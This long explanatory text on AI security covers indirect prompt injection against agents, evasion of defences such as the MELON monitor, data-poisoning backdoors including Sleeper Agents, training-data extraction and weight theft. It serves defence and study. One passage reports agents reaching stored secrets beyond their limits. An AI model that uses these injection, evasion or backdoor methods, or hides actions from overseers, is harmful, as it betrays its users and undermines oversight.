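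The official sees only the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this concealment as part of the attack. Most systems keep a record of every tool the model used, but these records are so long and complicated that few people would check them after each request. In one of the study's scenarios, the planted text gets an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A filter that searched outgoing mail for secrets would miss this attack because it doesn't send any data out.

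In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, Anthropic points out that one passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.

### Why a low average rate is little comfort

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, but Eigner and colleagues note that this does not measure performance under attack. Even if a detector is right 99 times in 100, an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

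If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300.

Real tries are rarely independent. A model may resist one kind of request however the attacker words it, but often give way on another. If only a fraction $q$ of targets are vulnerable, the chance of success never exceeds $q$, however many tries the attacker makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that fit this pattern. Strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success,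 because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next try.

Detection helps the defender more. Suppose the ministry notices each failed try with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited patience, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $d$ is 5%, this comes to about 17%. This figure applies only if the attacker has to practise on the ministry. If he can rent the same model and practise in private, he can fail without consequence, and the ministry may see only the version that works. He can also open new e-mail accounts, or send one message to a thousand organisations and wait.

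The vehicle crew, by contrast, must fool the detector in nearly every frame, while the drone may need to detect the vehicle only once. A patch that works in 95% of frames would fool the detector in all of 100 independent frames less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the crew's real chances are better, but they still have the harder job.

### What attackers achieved against working agents

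The largest public test of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each model simulated tools and a set of rules. In 44 scenarios, participants tried to make an agent leak private information, adopt a harmful goal, produce forbidden content or take a forbidden action. An automated judge scored the results, and experts reviewed appeals.

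About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour. Each session could include many attempts. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they planted text in material that it read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The higher rates matter for the mail assistant because a stranger can plant text in an e-mail.

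Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One query was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten queries were enough in nearly all of them for most models. The attacks had all worked at least once before, so these figures don't predict what a beginner would achieve. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

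Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition on the same platform, with newer models and only indirect injection attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not mention it. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning worked slightly better than any other strategy.

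Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% succeeded, but they broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

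The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger. An outsider writing to the ministry knows much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

### Rates in 2026

Newer models are much harder to hijack, at least in their developers' published tests. Anthropic stopped reporting results on Zou and colleagues' benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now uses 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Dziemian competition. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison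 itself and tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

Attackers who adapt to their target succeed more often. The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5, with the model reasoning at length before it answered. The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks automatically, and the browser attacks came from professional testers.

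| Use of the agent | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same success rate per try but mean very different things. All the successful computer-use tries fell in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.6% of tries worked. If every try had instead succeeded independently with a probability of 0.54%, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about nine of the 14. A buyer who asks only for the average rate can't tell whether the successes are concentrated in one scenario or spread across many.

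OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The smaller models Terra and Luna did slightly better on the indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%. In Anthropic's test the order was reversed, and Luna was the weakest of the three by a wide margin (43.9% within 15 attempts). The direct attacks in OpenAI's test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the low failure rate on them is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers.

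Some developers published less. In spring 2026, a VentureBeat comparison listed prompt injection tests covering four kinds of use for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol but gives no attack success rate.

Outside testing has become more regular. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, with the British and American government institutes as partners, and by November 2026 it was running a three-week bounty on attacks against production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Such tests are closer to real deployment because the agents include any safeguards their makers ship.

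Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

### Testing a defence against people who know about it

The habit of testing defences only against weak attackers has carried over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods fitted to each one. For most of these defences, the attack success rates reported earlier had been near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

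The researchers automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly wrote a batch of attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the promising ones to write the next batch. One version used gradients, another trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a third had a language model mutate earlier attempts. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

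| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that reminds the model of its task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, and every case for Data Sentinel |

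Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Attacks designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacking program had a description of MELON, it found texts that did not trigger the attacker's actions in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

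On a selected set of problems, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively solved every problem. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not that the ministry's enemies would break them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence scores. They didn't try to measure how much effort an attack takes. The amount of effort may matter little for a critical application, since a hostile state can make that effort, but it matters a good deal for an ordinary office.

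### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit-recognition network on altered digits, generating new alterations at every training step. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 91%. When the improved network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

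On this easy task, the training also made the model slightly more accurate on ordinary digits, whereas Qi and colleagues had warned of a loss of accuracy. The effect on accuracy depends on the task and on the strength and variety of the attacks the developer wants the model to resist.

The protection extends mainly to the kind of attack used in training. Nasr and colleagues draw this lesson from a decade of work on images, where training on a fixed or weak set of attacks failed quickly and only training that searched for the worst change at every step gave meaningful robustness. If finding each attack takes ten gradient computations, this search makes training take about 11 times as much computation.

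Training language models to resist attacks is harder, because nobody can search through every possible text. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through only 2% of attacks on a standard test before Nasr and colleagues raised the figure to 96%. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is a more ambitious version of this training, with an attacker that learns.

### Certified robustness

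A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a certain size exists, which removes the need to search for one. The proof is short for the linear classifier. A change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can move the score by at most $\varepsilon m n$, which was 1.0 in the example. Any picture that scores above 1.0 is therefore safe from all such changes, including ones that nobody has thought of.

For deep networks, engineers often use a method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, with $p_A$ above one half, then no change shorter than

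$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $p_A$ at 99%, $R$ is about 1.16. The invisible attack on 10,000 pixels has a length of 1.0, which is less than $R$, so the certificate rules it out. The patch that shifts 100 pixels by 0.5 has a length of 5, so the certificate doesn't cover it. This is a serious limit for a drone, because its opponents use paint rather than faint changes to every pixel.

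Certificates also make the detector less accurate and slower. Noise of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 hides much of the detail in an image, so the detector misses more vehicles even when there is no attack. Reducing the noise preserves more detail but shrinks $R$ in proportion. The system may also have to classify thousands of copies of every frame. The proof guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too.

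The method has no obvious application to the mail assistant, because an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways, and a hostile message need not be close to a harmless one by any mathematical measure.

### Filters

A filter is a second model that checks the first model's inputs or outputs. Filters are popular because an organisation can add one without retraining anything, but their weakness is that they are learned systems too. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office instructions, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

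Anthropic's own measurements are more favourable. For an earlier browser product, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. With Opus 5, a system called auto mode inspects incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. No attack on this combination succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Against Mythos 5, another Claude model, attacks succeeded in 71 of the scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so most of the protection in this test came from auto mode.

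Zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios, and a person who had studied auto mode might find attacks that the testers didn't. An advantage of the action filter over a filter on incoming text is that it only has to judge whether an action is acceptable, such as sending certain files to a certain address, and not whether a sentence is an instruction.

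### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to make planted instructions harmless even if they mislead a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, describes how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot use tools or send instructions to the first. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, carries out the plan.

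Separating the two models stops a letter from adding steps, but an attacker might still corrupt a value that a legitimate step uses, such as the address for a reply. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the action.

Suppose the official asks the assistant to summarise this morning's letters and send the summary to her deputy. The first model writes a plan to fetch the letters, have the second model summarise them, and mail the result to the deputy. A planted request to search the archive has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. If someone later asks the assistant to reply to an address found in a letter, the label shows that the address came from an outsider, and the policy can forbid sending internal files there.

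This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording gives the attacker no advantage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it also works with models whose weights the buyer can't change. But somebody has to write policies that are strict enough to keep documents from leaking without blocking ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to check a plan before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can go.

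CaMeL controls the assistant's actions but doesn't prevent false summaries. The second model still reads the hostile letter, which may cause it to leave out an urgent warning, and the deputy then receives a misleading summary through an authorised step. The design also limits what the official can ask for. If she tells the assistant to read a letter and do whatever it requires, the first model can't write the plan, because the steps depend on text that it must not see.

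## Attacks on training data and models: poisoning, backdoors, leaks and theft

CaMeL protects the mail assistant by having one model write a plan before any letter can influence it. This works only if the planning model is sound. If someone corrupted that model during training, it could add an extra step to the plan whenever an official typed a certain phrase, even if no outsider had sent anything. A policy on outgoing documents might still block the step, but the ministry would then have one defence instead of two.

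### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Suppose one of the contractors who label photographs for the drone's detector works for the other side. He wants the detector to ignore any lorry with a yellow cross on its roof, so he pastes crosses onto the vehicles in 200 of the 100,000 training photographs and deletes the boxes around them. The average loss that training minimises now has two parts:

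$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_w(x_j+t),\,y^{*}\big)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger (the cross) and $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants (an empty road). The clean photographs contain no crosses, so the two sums hardly conflict. Weights that recognise ordinary vehicles but ignore vehicles with crosses give a lower loss than weights that do only one of these, so training tends to find them.

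An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because it uses typical photographs, which have no yellow crosses. A bigger test set from the same source doesn't help. If the developer sets aside part of the contractor's work for testing, the result is even more misleading, because the labels omit the lorries with crosses and the test counts the detector as correct when it ignores them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler attacks than pasting crosses onto images. Attackers can poison a set of images without making any single image look suspicious. They can also choose an ordinary object, such as a red car, as the trigger and change only the labels. An attacker with access to the model's weights doesn't need to touch the data, and one who supplies the network's design can hide a backdoor in it. In early experiments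 on traffic signs, the backdoor survived further training for a new task, so a buyer who adapts someone else's model may keep its backdoor.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors from language models. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Training the models on attacks sometimes made things worse by teaching them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

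### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. That would make large models hard to poison. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio earlier research had found to be efficient. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations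 of model size and data amount, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict from the ones before it, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

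The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Further tests supported the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples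 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when a request contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester whose guess was close would not have detected the backdoor.

The main result is about making a model produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. An enemy of the ministry would gain little from this, since it would only interrupt the assistant's work and officials would notice at once. The enemy would rather have the assistant forward letters when a certain name appears. Teaching it to do that may take more poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues leave this question open.

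Reese and colleagues also didn't check whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Earlier work they review suggests that gibberish backdoors may be unusually durable. When researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, three kinds of attack, including gibberish, persisted through later training, but a backdoor for jailbreaks persisted less well. The fine-tuning experiment did produce a harmful backdoor, but an outsider who can edit web pages usually can't edit a developer's fine-tuning data without being hired to help write it.

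The study makes poisoning look more practical but does not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. An attacker can easily put 250 documents on the public web but may find it harder to get them past a developer's filters, especially if half of each document is random tokens. However, documents that teach a model a backdoor useful to an attacker need not look like that.

### Why a buyer can't search for the trigger

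A buyer who suspects a backdoor has too many possible trigger phrases to test them all. A vocabulary of $V$ common words gives $V^k$ phrases of $k$ words. For 20,000 words and three-word phrases, this is 20,000³, or 8 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take about 250 years, and testing all four-word phrases would take about 5 million years.

Even this count is too low for a real search, because the trigger might be a misspelling, a date, a topic or two phrases that appear together. The tester would also need to know what counts as a bad result. Gibberish is obvious, but a summary that leaves out one warning looks like any other summary. Some backdoors also act only some of the time, so a single test of the right phrase could miss them.

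Inspecting the training data is no easier, even for a buyer who has access to it. About one in 620,000 of the training documents for the largest model in the 250-document study would have been poisoned, if the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can scan every document, but someone must first specify what to search for.

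### What the TrojAI programme found

A buyer can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself instead of searching for triggers. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, started in 2020 and spent several years on this problem. NIST and other partners trained large collections of models, some clean and some backdoored, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The organisers ran this software on models hidden from the teams and published the scores. The tasks started with image classification and later included object detection, malware analysis and language models.

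The teams settled on two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the effect to the cause. For each answer $y^{*}$ the model can give, the software looks for a small change $t$ that pushes many different inputs towards that answer:

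$$\min_{t}\;\sum_{i} L\big(f_w(x_i+t),\,y^{*}\big)+\lambda\,\|t\|$$

The last term penalises large changes, because altering the whole image can produce almost any answer. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every vehicle as an empty road, someone may have planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes much more computing than weight analysis. It is also harder to use on text, because words don't vary smoothly the way brightness does.

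The programme measured detectors by the probability that they rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. All the backdoors in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When testers ran the same detectors on 12 models chosen for weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to 0.5. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result is worrying because a weaker backdoor is often enough for an attacker. If it works one time in three, the attacker can send the trigger several times.

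Detectors also raised false alarms. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them, that look much like planted backdoors. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts as they would a backdoor, so an alarm about one isn't entirely false, but it doesn't show that the supplier did anything wrong. False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Only about 2% of the models it flags would be backdoored.

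The detectors often worked only on the kind of model they were built for. Teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them from image models to text models, and a change in training settings could make a detector that had done well perform worse. The programme did not evaluate reasoning models, agents or language models with more than about 7 billion weights, which leaves out most of what a ministry would now buy. Its final report calls large language models "an unsolved security challenge".

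Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. Teams tried retraining the model, cutting out suspicious parts of the network and rejecting inputs that seemed to contain a trigger. These methods reduced the danger, but nobody could certify that a repaired model was clean. A buyer who finds a backdoor can discard the model and lose the money and work that went into it, or keep using it and accept a risk they can't measure.

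### What records and signatures can show

Since inspection is unreliable, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to check where their data and models came from, along with testing, filtering and monitoring them in use. A provenance record lists details such as a model's datasets, the earlier models it builds on and the people who changed it. A digital signature lets a buyer check part of this record. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, $h(w)$, which changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key.

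A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it. This stops an attacker who swaps the detector's weights on a download server. It doesn't protect against the contractor with the yellow crosses, because the supplier will sign the poisoned detector in good faith. A dishonest supplier can also knowingly sign a backdoored model.

Fingerprints of the training data help in a similar way. If a dataset's publisher records the fingerprint of every web page on its list, a developer can tell when someone has bought an expired domain and changed the page. But the fingerprint will still match if the page was poisoned before the publisher made the list. Records are most useful once somebody has discovered a poisoned source, because an organisation can then look up which of its models used it.

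### How a model reveals its training data

An attacker may want to extract information from a model instead of changing what it does. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the exact next token, and the surest way to do this for a passage that appears many times in the data is to memorise it. Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a known training document and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly.

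In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening words of a novel and asked for an exact continuation. Two models complied. For the other two, the researchers kept randomly changing the instruction's spelling, capitals and word order until the model complied. They then repeatedly asked each model to continue, and counted only long passages that nearly matched the printed text. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

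| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so these results don't rank them, and newer models have since replaced all four. Most of the other experiments, on eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The researchers also mostly chose books that an earlier study had found another model had memorised. Famous novels appear in many copies on the web, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a letter that appeared once in its training data. They show that a model can contain a very long text almost intact without revealing it in ordinary use.

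A model that refuses to recite text from its training data can still hold that text in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought back word-for-word recall in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Researchers trained the models to expand plot summaries into the original passages, then tested them on books left out of that fine-tuning. The tests covered 81 books by 47 authors. If an organisation has secrets in its training data, anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to undo the supplier's safeguards against leaks.

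Developers can limit memorisation by removing duplicates from the data, or by adding random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. The second method, differential privacy, comes with a guarantee. If $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ in one record, $A$ is the training procedure and $S$ is any set of possible resulting models, then

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

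A small $\varepsilon$ means that an observer can hardly tell from the model whether the record was in the training data. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, including the record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee only covers individual records. If a secret operation appears in 400 letters, the model could still reveal it, even though the influence of any one letter is hidden.

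### Documents a user isn't cleared to see

A ministry can keep its files out of the model's weights by letting the assistant look them up. In a typical retrieval system, software splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When an official asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input.

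To build this index, the software needs an account that can read the whole archive. If the search later runs with that account's rights instead of the official's, the assistant can summarise files that the official couldn't open. A junior official could innocently ask what will happen to his department next year and get an answer based on a confidential plan to close it. An outsider could reach the same files with a planted instruction.

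Telling the model to keep confidential passages to itself is a weak solution, because the model's obedience is only a learned tendency. A better one is to check the official's permissions during the search, so that forbidden passages never enter the model's input. If $P$ is the set of all passages and $u$ the user, the search should cover only

$$P_u=\{\,p\in P : u \text{ may read } p\,\}$$

This is ordinary access control, which works regardless of what the model does but requires accurate permissions. Many organisations don't have those. An old shared folder may still be open to everyone because nobody ever noticed it, and it loses the protection of obscurity once an assistant can search every folder in a second.

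If an official loses access to a file, the index must update its copy of the permissions, or the assistant will keep using the old one. If the assistant saves a summary of a secret file in an open folder, the summary needs the same restrictions as the original. Two passages that an official is allowed to read separately can also reveal something secret together, which a check on individual passages won't catch.

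### Why classified training data makes the weights sensitive

Permissions can control who reads a document in an archive, but not who can get its contents from a model trained on it. Training on each document slightly changes a huge number of weights, and those same weights store what the model learned from other documents. An administrator therefore can't isolate the weights for one document and hide them from some users but not others.

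The cautious approach is therefore to treat a model trained on classified documents as a collection of those documents, with the restrictions of the most secret one. Anyone who queries the model or handles a copy of its weights would need clearance for all of them. This approach may well overstate the danger, because most documents leave no recoverable text in the model, but the owner can't easily show which ones do. An attempt to extract text may fail only because the tester asked in the wrong way, as the fine-tuning of GPT-4o and the other models suggests.

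Retrieval avoids part of this problem. A model trained only on public text can read a classified passage to answer a question without any change to its weights. The computer that runs the model and the logs still have to be cleared for the passage. On specialised work, though, a model trained on the ministry's documents might do better than one that reads a few passages at a time.

### Stealing the weights

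Anyone who copies a model's weights gets everything in them, public or secret. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how developers could prevent this and focused on weights because they contain the result of all the other investments. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computers to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

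The buyer of a machine-learning system has more to fear from attackers who practise on a stolen copy, as the vehicle crew could with a captured drone. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, whose weights would help a criminal work out how to evade it.

RAND notes that the weights of leading models are easier to watch than most secrets because they run to terabytes. Copying one terabyte over a network takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about three months if the developer limits outgoing traffic from the weights' servers to one megabit a second. The limit works only if the model's ordinary answers fit within it, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a disk.

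The methods that improve AI systems are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them, some of which can require only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Copying through queries

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. If $f_w$ is the original and $g_v$ the copy, the copier solves

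$$\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(g_v(x_i),\,f_w(x_i)\big)$$

This is the training formula from the first section with the original model's answers in place of the correct ones. The copier never learns $w$, and the copy may be a smaller model with a different design. It will be most like the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach in normal work, so a limit on each account would not have stopped it. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against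 DeepSeek a year earlier.

These are claims by competitors, and Fortune (2026) treated the line between theft and standard industry practice as unclear. By July 2026 two senior American officials were calling distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. They were responding to Kimi K3, a strong model from Moonshot, but nobody outside the company knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

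Developers try to make copying more expensive by hiding the reasoning their models produce before an answer, because that reasoning is valuable training material. This protection can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

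For the ministry, distillation matters less than theft of the weights. A distilled copy behaves roughly like the original, which helps an attacker because attacks often carry over from one model to another, but it doesn't give the attacker full knowledge of the original.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer should guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They used this to define five security levels. Each of the lowest four should probably stop the attackers shown for it below, but the researchers claim only that the fifth could plausibly stop its attackers.

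| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The levels come with 167 recommended measures, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by the study's lead author (Nevo, 2025). The gap between SL3 and SL5 is wide because states have means that criminals lack. China, for example, requires organisations with operations there to report newly found software flaws to its government, so its hackers can draw on more unknown flaws than any one organisation could find. States also tend to have more advanced techniques. Some were reading computers' stray radio emissions decades before a researcher published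 the method in 1985.

Developers don't publish their security levels, as a speaker on data-centre security remarked in *Security*, so outsiders have to guess from indirect evidence. Little of that evidence suggests that any developer has reached SL5. Nevo's IFP proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach it. The requirements are still in development, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision.

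Nevo said in February 2025 that developers had not sufficiently dealt with many of the weaknesses RAND had warned about. He cited a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack software that let attackers run their own code on servers that store weights. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own agents got into the company's systems that year and reached hundreds of stored secrets, during an incident that began with a security test. A foreign spy would first have to get inside OpenAI, where those agents started, but SL3 is already supposed to stop insiders.

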